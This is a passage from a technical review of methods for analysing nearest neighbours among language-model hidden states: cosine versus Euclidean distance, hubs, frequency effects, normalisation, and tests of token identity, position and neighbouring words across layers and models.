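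$$\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{R^2}=\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^2+1-2\,\frac{r}{R}\,c$$

The right-hand side is 1 when $r/R=0.2$ and $c=0.1$, and it is still 1 when $r/R=0.8$ and $c=0.4$, although the state then points much closer to the final direction. Mudarisov and colleagues found that Euclidean distances stayed nearly constant in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B while the directions moved closer. An analyst using only Euclidean distance would have missed that change.

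### Hubs

A hub is a state that appears in very many neighbour lists. For each state $x$, Nielsen and colleagues count $N_k(x)$, the number of other states that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $N_k$ is always $k$, because each state lists $k$ neighbours. Most counts are near $k$ in a space with few dimensions, but in high-dimensional spaces a few states are often hubs and most appear in almost no lists. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, summarises this imbalance.

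Some points appear in the nearest-neighbour lists of many others, usually because distances become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with random points from a bell-shaped distribution. In 300 dimensions, most pairs are about 25 units apart and no pair is closer than 20, while in three dimensions some pairs are almost touching. When all distances are similar, a point slightly closer to the centre is slightly nearer to all the others, so it enters many of their lists without being close to any of them.

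Researchers looked for hubs in five decoders of about 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections. They represented each passage by the last layer's hidden state for its last token. With $k=10$, they defined a hub as a state that appeared in at least 100 nearest-neighbour lists, ten times the average. Hubs appeared under Euclidean distance, and their neighbours were passages with unrelated content. The same problem arose with vectors scaled to unit length, so switching to cosine distance does not solve it.

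Some hubs are legitimate. When Nielsen and colleagues ranked vocabulary items by their predicted probability after each passage, the hubs were frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. On one text collection, Pythia, one of the five models, was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. When the researchers compared the output vectors of vocabulary items with each other, however, most hubs were junk, such as long runs of spaces, and had no correlation with frequency. An analyst should therefore inspect the hubs before deciding whether to remove them.

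Hubs alone can also raise an agreement score above chance. Suppose 70% of states are nouns and 30% are verbs, but noun hubs are so common that nouns fill 90% of the places in the neighbour lists. Even if neighbours had nothing to do with a state's own class, agreement would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. The usual chance level would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Computing chance from the labels that fill the lists prevents this error.

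Of the dozen or so remedies that Nielsen and colleagues list, cross-domain similarity local scaling is one of the simpler ones. It replaces the cosine with

$$s(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-m(x)-m(y)$$

where $m(x)$ is the average cosine between $x$ and its own nearest neighbours. A hub is similar to many states, so its $m$ is high and it drops down the lists. The drawback is that a state in the middle of a genuinely tight group also has a high $m$, and the correction can push it out of lists where it belongs. Removing the worst hubs from the candidate pool and rescoring is a cruder alternative, but its effect is easier to see.

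### Word frequency

Balancing the sample by word type does not remove the effect of word frequency on the vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel cite a 2015 study by Schnabel and colleagues, which found that static embeddings contain a lot of information about frequency and that this biases cosine.

In contextual models, frequency also affects how far a word's occurrences spread out. Ethayarajh found that words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest same-word similarities at every layer. He attributes this to the variety of contexts they appear in, since these words don't have many meanings. If a frequent word spreads widely while a rarer one stays in a tight group, fewer of the frequent word's nearest neighbours will be the same word, even when the pool contains equal numbers of both. His measurements include the dominant dimensions, though, which may account for part of the difference.

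Word frequency also affects the corrections, because a few common words and punctuation marks in natural text have a large influence on the mean and the standard deviations. Estimating both from a sample with the same number of occurrences of each word type avoids this. Reporting agreement separately for common and rarer words shows whether one group is responsible for the result.

### What the corrections can destroy

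Each correction is based on an assumption about which differences are unimportant, and the property under test may depend on exactly those differences.

| Correction | What it changes | What it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Centring (subtract the mean) | Cosine order only, as Euclidean distances stay the same | Reliable directions for states near the mean, whose remaining vectors are short and noisy |
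| Standardisation (centre, then divide each dimension by its standard deviation) | Gives all dimensions equal variance | A property that depends on a few high-variance dimensions, while noise in weak dimensions gains influence |
| Removing leading directions (centre, then delete the directions of greatest variance) | Removes dominant patterns, even those spread over many dimensions | Any property that those directions contain, such as position |
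| Scaling to unit length | Makes Euclidean order match cosine order | Differences in length |

Timkey and van Schijndel compared centring, standardisation and the removal of seven leading directions by measuring how well the resulting cosines matched human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardisation worked best overall and improved the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone did not substantially improve the match in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few dimensions still varied too much. Removing seven directions generally worked but left a poor match in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. For RoBERTa, removing only one direction worked better.

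This evidence favours standardisation for studies of word meaning, but it is weak evidence about position or grammar. The test used a single vector for each word, averaged over 200 to 500 sentences, so a correction that deleted all information about position would not have lowered the score.

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states combine general information about a word and its part of speech with information specific to that pairing. They studied 78 English word forms that can be nouns or verbs, in six decoders from two families, BabyLM and Pythia. For each form, they averaged its states as a noun and, separately, as a verb, then divided the variation among these averages into shares for the word, the part of speech and the pairing. They compared these shares at the deepest layer with and without dividing each dimension by its standard deviation.

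Rescaling hardly changed the pairing's share in any model. In the largest Pythia model, that share was 0.242 with rescaling and 0.238 without. The class share in that model changed more, from 0.086 with rescaling to 0.124 without. The overlap between word and class information was about four times as large without rescaling, though still small at 0.023. In the three BabyLM models, none of these measurements changed by more than 0.002.

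The Pythia result suggests that part of the difference between nouns and verbs lies in high-variance dimensions, which rescaling shrinks. It doesn't show whether 0.086 or 0.124 is the better estimate. Houghton and colleagues compared averages, not neighbours, but a neighbour study of part of speech could have the same problem, and reporting results with and without rescaling would reveal it.

### Checks before trusting a neighbour list

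1. Find neighbours with both cosine and Euclidean distance and measure how far the lists overlap. If they differ, check whether vector lengths explain the difference.
2. Calculate each dimension's share of the total variance and of the average cosine. Remove the largest one, then the largest three, and recompute the lists.
3. Repeat the analysis after centring and after standardisation, using a sample balanced by word type, and report all versions.
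4. Count how many lists each state appears in. Inspect the most common neighbours and rescore without them.
5. Rescore without first tokens and punctuation, and separately for common and rarer words.
6. Read a few dozen lists with their sentences, including some from states with low agreement.

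## Testing for token identity

The token identity test measures how often a state's nearest neighbours belong to the same word type as the state itself. Voita and colleagues draw the other candidate neighbours from closely related words, such as "are" and "was" for "is", so a score that falls towards the 10% chance level means that the states of these words are mixing.

### Results for the three objectives

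Voita and colleagues tracked this agreement through the six layers of their three models. It falls steadily from bottom to top in the LM, and much less in the MT encoder. In the MLM it falls and then rises near the top, and the companion page, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, concludes that this model preserves token identity best. The paper plots the curves without listing values, so readers can compare only their shapes, which closely match those of the paper's separate mutual-information estimates.

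Each curve fits the model's training objective. The LM is trained to predict the next word, and much the same words can follow "she is" and "she was", so its top-layer states for "is" and "was" can move close together with little effect on the prediction. A translation into German requires "ist" for one and "war" for the other, so keeping their states apart is more useful in the MT encoder. The MLM is trained to predict the word at each selected position. Some selected words are left unchanged in the input, and nothing marks them as selected, so it is useful for the model to prepare a prediction at every position.

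Voita and colleagues divide the MLM's curve into two stages, context encoding and token reconstruction. In their view, the model partly loses the word's identity in the lower layers and then recovers it using other tokens. Neighbour agreement alone can't establish this loss. Suppose that "is" and "was" differ by one unit in one direction, while different contexts move both words by five units in other directions. Most neighbours will then reflect context, even though the difference between the words is intact. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) recovered most input tokens from BERT's upper layers with a learned map, so much of the information about token identity does survive there.

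### Plots of "is", "are", "was" and "were"

Voita and colleagues also plotted the states of these four words at each layer, with one colour per word. In the LM, the colours mix increasingly towards the top layers, and in the MT encoder they mix less. In the MLM, they end up separate.

The MLM plot provides an extra test because Voita and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens, as in training. A masked "is" and a masked "were" start from the same mask embedding and differ only in position. The masked states form their own cluster in the first layer, then separate by the original word in higher layers. Information about that word can only have come from the context, so context supplies token identity at least at these positions.

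The plots use t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together. It can't keep all of them together, because 513 points can all be equally far from each other in 512 dimensions, but only three can on a plane. Colours that overlap in the plot may therefore be separate in the full space, and the projection may create a cluster's clean edges. Cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters are also unreliable, and the plot can change with the method's settings and random starting point. The plots can reveal unexpected patterns, such as the masked cluster, but supporting a claim about mixing requires neighbour counts from the full space. The plots also cover only four forms of one verb.

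### The untrained baseline

A high identity score need not result from training. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) studied LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and update a running state. They trained some on translation, language modelling and two other objectives, and left others at their random starting values. They then used a classifier to predict, from the hidden state at one word, which of about 1,000 candidate words appeared a fixed number of steps away. In "I love NLP", for example, it might predict "I" from the state at "NLP". The classifier did worse with every trained network than with the untrained ones.

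Voita and colleagues see the same process in their own curves, since an untrained network has no objective that would force it to discard its input. The parallel with Zhang and Bowman is loose, because their classifier predicted a nearby word rather than the state's own word, they counted no neighbours, and they studied recurrent networks rather than transformers. Their result is a good reason to run an untrained baseline, but it doesn't show how that baseline would score in a neighbour test.

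A rough calculation suggests that even an untrained model could score very high on a test for token identity. Suppose the model gives each word type a random vector of 512 numbers, each with a variance of 1, and its layers then add an equally large random vector for the context. Two occurrences of the same word differ only in the context part, so their average squared distance is 1,024, compared with 2,048 for two different words, which differ in both parts. Both distances typically vary by only about 6%, so nearly every nearest neighbour would be another occurrence of the same word.

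Zhang and Bowman found that a classifier can appear to detect grammatical knowledge when it is relying on word identity. With all the labelled data, their classifiers predicted part of speech with 93.8% accuracy from an untrained network's first layer, compared with 97.0% from the best trained network. With 1% of the data, accuracy was 74.5% and 94.8% respectively. They attribute the untrained network's 93.8% to memorisation, because a classifier given enough examples can learn which combinations of words go with which tags.

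A neighbour study should therefore also report the identity score of the same architecture with random parameters. Both scores should use the trained model's closest words as the competing words, because the closest words in a random embedding table are arbitrary. The trained model may well score lower from the first layer on, since training gives related words such as "is" and "was" similar embeddings, and the lower score would then be a sign of learning.

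### Current decoder models

Osman and colleagues found that agreement falls late in Qwen3-8B, much as it did in the 2019 LM. Agreement stays high before that partly because their pools of unrelated nouns made the test easy.

Indirect evidence suggests that seven more decoders also group states by word. Osman and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances to a state's $k$-th neighbour and to the neighbour halfway down the list. If the $m$ occurrences of a noun form a tight group, the $k$-th neighbour must come from outside it once $k$ reaches $m$, and the estimate should start to change there. Without such groups, there would be no reason to expect a change at $k=m$. As predicted, the estimate began to change there in all eight models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B, this also happened with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs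 and names. The groups loosen in the last layers, and Osman and colleagues write that they don't fully understand why.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares two states of the same ambiguous word in different contexts, in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The two states are furthest apart in the middle layers and move partly back together in the final layers, where Osman and colleagues found the lowest agreement. These findings can both hold, because agreement also depends on how close other words are. For example, if the distance between two occurrences of "bank" shrinks from 10 to 6 while the distance to the nearest other word shrinks from 15 to 5, the occurrences have moved closer together, but the nearest neighbour is now a different word.

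### Comparing early states with final states

Mudarisov and colleagues tested the influence of the input token in another way. They took the last token of each text and asked whether its state at an early layer was already closer to its own final state than to the final states of other texts. Let $x_{\ell,i}$ be the state for text $i$ after layer $\ell$, $y_i$ its final state, and $y_j$ the final states of $M$ other texts. The competitor fraction is the share of those others that are closer:

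$$A_{\ell,i}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_{\ell,i},y_j)<d(x_{\ell,i},y_i)\big]$$

If the early state contained no information about its final state, the average would be about 0.5. At the last layer, the average is zero by construction.

For the test of token identity, they collected 2,000 texts per model, 40 for each of 50 frequent final tokens, all 40 from different documents. They then compared each text with two sets of 39 others. The texts in the same-token set end in the same token, and those in the different-token set end in other tokens. With cosine distance at the first layer, the fractions were:

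| Model | Same-token set | Different-token set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.364 (about 14 of 39) | 0.058 (about 2 of 39) |
| Gemma-7B | 0.253 (about 10 of 39) | 0.059 (about 2 of 39) |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a final state was about six times as likely to be a competitor if its text ended in the same token. Token identity therefore contributes to the early similarity. Context also contributes, because 0.364 is below 0.5 even though every text in that set has the same last token.

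These fractions compare states from the first layer with states from the last, so they don't measure neighbour agreement. The final states may retain the input token, or texts that end in the same token may have similar final states because similar words come next. After "of", for example, the next word is often "the". The second explanation has some support from the same study, in which final states with the same top prediction were closer together on average in all six models. Comparing texts with the same last token but different predictions would help to separate the two explanations.

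Mudarisov and colleagues also removed the direction of the input token's embedding. With $e$ as that embedding scaled to unit length, the new state is

$$x' = x-(x\cdot e)\,e$$

For example, if $x=(3,4)$ and $e=(1,0)$, then $x'=(0,4)$. They changed each text's own final state in the same way. By cosine, first-layer states in all six models were still closer to their own final states than to the average alternative, by margins from 0.016 in Gemma-2B to 0.112 in Gemma-7B. By Euclidean distance, states first became closer to their own final states at layer 5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and at layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. Without the removal, they were closer from the first layer.

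This control removes less than it may seem to, because it deletes only one direction. The first layer has already transformed the embedding and may have copied token information into other directions. It is also unclear from the paper whether the alternative final states went through the same removal. If they didn't, each keeps a component orthogonal to $x'$, which increases its Euclidean distance from $x'$ and usually lowers its cosine similarity. Both effects favour the text's own final state, so they would make the remaining preference look somewhat stronger than it is.

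### Probe results on words and their forms

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the widest recent survey of word identity across layers, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers, called probes, on 25 models to predict a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). Linear probes identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers, but accuracy declined with depth. It fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large and stayed fairly high in Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy for inflection remained at 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer of the English models. In Turkish, which builds words from long chains of suffixes, lemma accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25, and inflection accuracy was somewhat lower than in English, at 0.85 to 0.92 throughout.

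Neither lemma nor inflection is the same as token identity. "Is", "are", "was" and "were" all have the lemma "be", so a space could mix them completely without losing the lemma. They differ mostly in inflection, which the probes could still recover at every layer. If that also holds for the LM of Voita and colleagues, its curve falls because this difference, though still present in the states, no longer determines which ones are close. Li and Subramani's measurements show how this can happen. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance and so dominates Euclidean distances, but a linear classifier can still recover inflection from the other directions.

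The lemma results call for some caution. As a control, Li and Subramani trained the classifiers on arbitrary labels, one assigned to each word. The real labels gave an advantage of 0.4 to 0.6 over the arbitrary ones for inflection but almost none for lemmas, so the lemma classifiers probably memorised individual words. The paper is also inconsistent about whether lemma information becomes nonlinear in deeper layers. In the results section, nonlinear classifiers beat linear ones in all languages, but in the analysis section, linear ones are ahead by 0.2 to 0.5.

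Training checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 cover the stages between the untrained baseline and these results. Probe accuracy for lemmas peaked early in training and then slowly declined. This would be expected if training gradually made word identity less prominent in the hidden states, but probe accuracy doesn't show whether the nearest neighbours changed at the same time.

### Variants, frequent words and easy pools

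Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can encode the same word differently depending on its capitalisation. According to *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), LLaMA-3 has separate vocabulary entries for "Running" and "running" but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". Mistral splits "RUNNING" into "R", "UN" and "NING", and Gemma-2 keeps it whole. In an example from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), changing only the case of letters in a seven-word sentence raised Gemma-2's token count from 10 to 14, and the two versions shared few tokens. Many vocabularies also have separate entries for a word with and without a space before it. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) treats this duplication as a known problem and cites a 2024 finding by Chai and colleagues that capitalised variants receive unrelated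 token representations.

A strict identity test counts matches between these variants as errors. Suppose a pool contains 600 occurrences of "the" and 400 of "The", and the model mixes them freely but keeps all other words out. Strict agreement is then 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, even though every neighbour is the same word. Embedding-based pools can make this worse, because the closest entries to "the" may include "The". Scoring the neighbours twice, once by exact token and once ignoring case and leading spaces, shows how many of the apparent errors come from these variants. Zhang and Bowman avoided most of the problem by using whole words and restoring the usual capitalisation before training.

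Split words cause the opposite error. If an analyst represents "RUNNING" by its last piece, as Li and Subramani do with split words, the exact token is "NING", which could also end "PLANNING" or "WINNING". States from these different words would then count as matches under the strict test.

Very frequent words can also lower the average because their states spread out unusually widely across contexts. Ethayarajh found that this spread grows with depth for words in general. Voita and colleagues found that frequent tokens change more between layers than rare ones in MT and LM, although in the LM the difference fades towards the top. In the MLM, rare tokens change more during the late recovery of identity. The same model can therefore produce different curves depending on whether the sample follows natural text or is balanced by word type.

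Li and Subramani's probing classifiers made the most lemma errors on rare words, probably because they had few examples of those words to learn from. Neighbour counts avoid this problem because they need no training examples.

Easy pools can hide a loss of token identity. Scoring the same states in two pools, one with random competing words and one with close competitors, directly tests for this. If agreement falls only in the pool with close competitors, the model has started to mix related words while still separating unrelated ones.

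## Testing for position

The position test checks whether occurrences of a word at similar places in their texts have similar hidden states. The score is the mean difference in position between a state and its five nearest neighbours. Testing each word separately prevents token identity from affecting the score. In a mixed pool, the neighbours of "however" might mostly be other occurrences of "however". Since that word often opens a sentence, its score would be low even if the states contained nothing about position.

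### The chance level

Suppose a word's occurrences spread evenly over the positions of a sentence with $n$ tokens. Of the $n^2$ ordered pairs of positions, $2(n-d)$ are $d$ places apart, so the expected difference between two random occurrences is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{n-1} d\cdot\frac{2(n-d)}{n^2}=\frac{n^2-1}{3n}\approx\frac{n}{3}$$

The chance level also depends on a state's position in the sentence. In a 30-token sentence, it is about 10 places overall, but 14.5 for a state at either end and 7.5 for one near the middle. A score of 7 is therefore almost no better than chance for a state in the middle but far better than chance for one at the end.

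Mixed sentence lengths raise the chance level. If half of a word's occurrences come from 10-token sentences and half from 50-token sentences, the average length is 30 tokens, but the chance level is about 15 places.

The best possible score depends on how many occurrences in the pool share each position. With 1,000 occurrences spread over 30 positions, about 33 share each position, so all five neighbours can match and the best possible score is 0. With two occurrences per position, only one neighbour can match, so even a perfectly ordered space would score about 0.8.

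### Position in the three 2019 models

Voita and colleagues found that the average difference grows with depth in the LM and the MLM, and grows less in the MT encoder. They also plotted occurrences of "it" with t-SNE, using darker colours for later positions. In the MT encoder, the occurrences were still visibly ordered by position at the last layer. As with token identity, they published curves without values, so it is unclear how close the LM and the MLM came to chance.

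They attribute the result to the training objectives. Whether a word is fifth or fifteenth in its sentence probably matters little for predicting the next word, so the LM can discard that information. Position is more useful in translation, where the decoder must recover the source word order from the encoder's states.

A more recent experiment supports this explanation for masked language modelling. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained small six-layer encoders and used linear regression to predict each token's position from its hidden state. In the encoder with added position vectors, the regression explained 82% of the variance in position at the fifth layer but only 24% at the sixth (the paper's text gives 34%).

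They also built an encoder that stores position and content in separate parts of each vector. When the final prediction used only the content part, position remained readable. When they retrained the model with a prediction step that used both parts, position became much harder to read in the last layer. The training objective therefore caused at least part of the loss of position information.

The 2019 curves could still have other causes. Position may remain in a state while larger differences in context determine which states are closest. In the encoder of Lequeu and colleagues, position was easy to read until the last layer, so a gradual rise in the neighbour score does not necessarily mean a gradual loss of information.

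Grammar could also produce the ordering in the MT encoder. Suppose half the occurrences of "it" are subjects, spread evenly over positions 1 to 10, and half are objects, spread evenly over positions 11 to 30. Chance is then about 10 places. If the states are grouped only by role, with no ordering within each group, the score will be about 5. That score would look like strong evidence for position, even though the states encode only grammatical role. Scoring subjects and objects separately would reveal this.

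### How position affects the distances

In a model with added position vectors, two occurrences of a word at positions $i$ and $j$ start out exactly $\|p_i-p_j\|$ apart. For the sine and cosine waves of Vaswani and colleagues, with frequencies $\omega_m$, the squared distance is

$$\|p_i-p_j\|^2=\sum_m 2\big(1-\cos(\omega_m(i-j))\big)$$

This depends only on the offset $i-j$ and is zero for two occurrences at the same position. With at least six occurrences at each position, the score is therefore 0 before the first layer and can only stay at 0 or rise after that.

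In a rotary model, all occurrences of a word start from the same vector, so the choice of neighbours before the first layer is arbitrary and the score should be at chance. Some software breaks ties by storage order, which can produce a false pattern if the file is sorted by position. The starting vectors contain no information about position, so a flat curve near chance doesn't mean that the model has lost any.

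*Short Data, Long Context* (2026) describes how differences between positions arise in a rotary model, using an input containing the same passage 64 times in a row. Before the rotation, the query vectors of a token and its copies had a cosine similarity of 1.0. The vectors differed after the rotation, and the differences grew through the layers. Context may account for part of this growth, because the first token of the input has no earlier text to attend to, while its copies do.

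Some decoders have no position encoding at all, and Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that nearby tokens still have similar states in such models. The reason is that each token averages over itself and all earlier tokens, so two nearby tokens average over almost the same set. If attention is uniform and the token vectors are unrelated and equally long, the averages over the first $m$ and the first $n$ tokens, with $m<n$, have a cosine of

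$$\cos=\sqrt{m/n}$$

Positions 10 and 11 then have a cosine of 0.95, and so do positions 100 and 110. Moving one position from position 10 therefore changes the state as much as moving ten positions from position 100.

Zuo and colleagues compared pairs of earlier tokens and measured how often the one closer to the current token also had the more similar state, which would be 50% by chance. They used six-layer decoders on four synthetic tasks, such as addition and reversing a string of digits. After one layer, the figure was 97–99% in untrained models and 80–95% in trained ones. In the trained models, it peaked at 96–99% in the second or third layer and fell to 76–85% by the last. An example from a model with bidirectional attention showed no such pattern, even though that model had added position vectors.

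These similarities are between tokens of the same text, so they give no reason to expect a low score when the neighbours come from different sentences. Averages over $m$ tokens of one text and $n$ tokens of an unrelated text share no terms, and under the same assumptions their squared distance is roughly proportional to $1/m+1/n$. For a given $m$, this is smallest when $n$ is large, so even an early state will tend to have late states as its nearest neighbours. But if a pool contains several occurrences from each passage, their shared context can lower the score unless the analyst excludes neighbours from the same text.

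### Separating position from context

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured position across texts by averaging. They split the state at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all states at a layer, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over text $c$ minus $\mu$. The last term is the remainder, which includes information specific to the token. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) similarly splits hidden states into a positional vector, which all inputs share, and a semantic vector.

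On web text, the size of the position part relative to the whole state (after subtracting $\mu$), averaged over the layers, was 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.78 in BERT, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2. These values fit the models' designs, since GPT-2 and BERT add position vectors, while BLOOM reduces attention to distant tokens and Llama 2 uses rotary encoding. The models also differ in size and training data, so the encoding may not explain the whole gap. The measure uses only the strongest direction in each set of vectors, so one extreme position could raise it.

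In GPT-2, the position averages lie on a smooth curve that spans only about 11 dimensions. Nearby positions have similar averages, so the mean difference is a suitable score. But Song and Zhong found abrupt breaks between positions in a small model trained on addition. For a model like that, the share of neighbours at exactly the same position would be a useful second score.

The position and context parts are nearly at right angles in GPT-2, with an average cosine of 0.05. Their contributions to squared distance therefore roughly add up, and position organises the neighbours only where its contribution is large enough relative to that of context. In Llama 2 the cosine is 0.19, above the 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random vectors, so the two parts are less clearly separated there.

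They also ran BLOOM on random tokens and found a similar low-dimensional curve. Random tokens have no subjects or objects, so grammar can't explain the curve. The neighbour test could therefore be checked by estimating $\mathrm{pos}_t$ from random tokens, subtracting it from the states of real sentences, and rescoring. If the score stays low, grammar or content is a more likely cause than position itself.

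### Rotary decoders and the first token

Rotary decoders can distinguish absolute positions, although they are designed to encode relative position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* They fitted each attention head's scores with a separate value for every offset between two tokens, then measured how much more variance absolute position explained. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gain was 30 percentage points for the first five positions, 3 points for positions 12 to 24, and 0.3 points from position 200 on. The gain declined similarly in the other two models.

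Much of this comes from the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones. The rule also helps explain the decline, since one more token makes less difference as the text gets longer. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the rule, the average gain fell to between 9% and 35% of its original level, depending on the model. These figures only approximate the rule's contribution, because the models were trained with it in place.

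These measurements are of attention, not of distances between states. If distances follow the same pattern, a neighbour test on a rotary decoder could find an effect among the first 25 positions and almost none among positions 200 to 1,000. Reporting early and late positions separately would keep the early ones from determining the average.

The evidence of position is weaker in a small decoder that compresses its keys and values into a shorter vector. Classifiers that used this vector to sort tokens into 16 position ranges were 13–22% accurate. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes this as near chance, but chance would be about 6% with equal ranges, so the vector contains some information about position.

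The first token needs separate treatment. Llama and Mistral put the same start marker before every text. The marker can attend only to itself, so its state does not depend on the text that follows, and Ruscio and colleagues found it identical across texts at every layer they measured. In the middle layers, it was about 14 times as long as a typical state. Qwen 2.5 adds no marker, so only texts that open with the same token share their first state.

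Such duplicates can make position look important. Suppose a tenth of a word's occurrences come first in their texts and the rest are spread evenly over positions 1 to 30. The identical first states score 0, which lowers the average by about 12%, even if no other state contains information about position.

### Absolute position, place in the sentence and word order

"Position" can mean at least three things. In "It rained. The unbelievable storm passed", if the tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into three pieces and counts the full stop as a token, "storm" is the eighth token of the text, the fifth token of its sentence and the third word of its sentence. Voita and colleagues processed sentences one at a time, so the first two counts were the same in their study, but they differ after the first sentence of a longer text.

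Lequeu and colleagues tested absolute position and progress through the sentence separately, on Wikipedia texts of 512 tokens. The table gives the share of variance that their linear regression explained:

| Position encoding | Absolute position: layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Progress through sentence: layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added vectors | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
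| Learned relative bias | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Rotary | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

A linear probe can recover little about absolute position from the rotary encoder, but it can recover progress through the sentence nearly as well as from the encoder with added position vectors. In the model with separate parts for position and content, information about progress through the sentence came entirely from the content part, which explained 76% of the variance at the third layer, while the position part explained 6%. The words and punctuation around a token evidently indicate how far along the sentence it is. A neighbour test for place in the sentence may therefore detect grammar and punctuation, even in a model that keeps no lasting record of token positions.

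Placing the same sentences after openings of different lengths changes each token's absolute position but not its position in the sentence. An analyst can then score the neighbours twice, once for whether they share an absolute position and once for whether they share a position in the sentence. The openings should be unrelated to the sentences, so that they change the context as little as possible.

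A word's position can also differ from its token position. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda gave GPT-2 Small a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A classifier then had to predict a word's number, from one to seven, using a middle-layer state at the word's last token. Among words that ended at the same token position, the guesses still tended towards the right word number, most clearly for the first few words. Nanda presents this as a few hours' work and warns that word number and token position were correlated in the data. The classifier could also use whether the last token begins with a space, because such a token must be a whole word, which makes a higher word number more likely.

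The same problem affects lists. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier has to identify a statement's place in a list of 20 statements about which object is in which box. The objects change places between prompts, so they don't reveal the order. But token position still rises with every statement, so a classifier or a neighbour test could use it instead of list order. Adding filler text of varying length between the statements would allow a comparison of states with the same place in the list but different token positions.

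## Testing for neighbouring words and the next word

This test takes many occurrences of one word and counts how often a state and its nearest neighbours have the same word on their left, or the same word on their right. As in the position test, using one word at a time prevents token identity from affecting the score.

Four sentences with "is" show how the count works. The last two columns give each state's nearest neighbour at two layers of an imaginary model.

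| | Sentence | Left word | Right word | Nearest, low layer | Nearest, high layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Today she *is* not at work | she | not | B | C |
| B | I think she *is* very tired | she | very | A | D |
| C | Outside it *is* not raining | it | not | D | A |
| D | In March it *is* very cold | it | very | C | B |

At the low layer, all four nearest neighbours share the left word and none share the right word. At the high layer, the counts reverse. Each state has three candidate neighbours, of which one shares its left word and one shares its right word, so a random choice would match the left word one time in three, and likewise the right word.

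In real samples, chance levels differ between the left and right neighbours. Suppose "the" follows a word in 30% of that word's occurrences, while all other neighbours on either side are rare. Chance is then about 9% on the right and close to zero on the left, so a score of 10% would be barely above chance on the right but well above it on the left.

Rare neighbouring words also limit the score. If "turtle" comes before "is" three times in 1,000 occurrences, each of those three states has only two possible matches, so with $k=5$ it can score at most 40%. A state whose left word appears only once always scores zero. These limits are the same at every layer, so they lower the whole curve but can't make it rise or fall between layers.

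### Results for LM and MLM

Voita and colleagues ran this test on their sample of 100 word types. In the LM, agreement on the left word falls with depth and agreement on the right word rises. In the MLM, agreement on both words rises until the second of the six layers, then falls.

They had expected the LM result, since a model that predicts the next word can discard some of the past as it forms the prediction. They suggest that the MLM result may reflect context encoding and token reconstruction, the same two stages reflected in its token identity curve.

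As in the other tests, the paper plots these curves without listing values, and its text doesn't discuss the MT encoder. It also gives no chance levels, so a higher curve for the right-hand word at some layer could reflect only a higher chance level.

### Prediction and access

Agreement on the word to the right means different things in the two models. The MLM is an encoder, so attention can copy information about that word into the state. The LM is a decoder and has no access to that word, so its agreement can rise above chance only if contexts that make the same next word likely have similar states.

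This also limits how high the agreement can go. Let $p_i(w)$ be the probability that word $w$ really follows context $i$ in the language. For two occurrences from unrelated texts, the probability of sharing the next word is

$$\sum_w p_i(w)\,p_j(w)\;\le\;\max_w p_i(w)$$

If "not" follows both contexts 60% of the time and "very" 40% of the time, the two occurrences share their next word with probability 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%, even though the contexts are equivalent. A decoder's right-word agreement here can't be expected to exceed 60%, the accuracy of the best possible guess from that context. Averaged over all states, the limit is the accuracy of the best possible next-word predictor. If that accuracy were 45%, a score of 40% would be close to the maximum. An encoder has access to the right word, so the same score would be far below its maximum.

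### The previous word, the actual next word and the predicted next word

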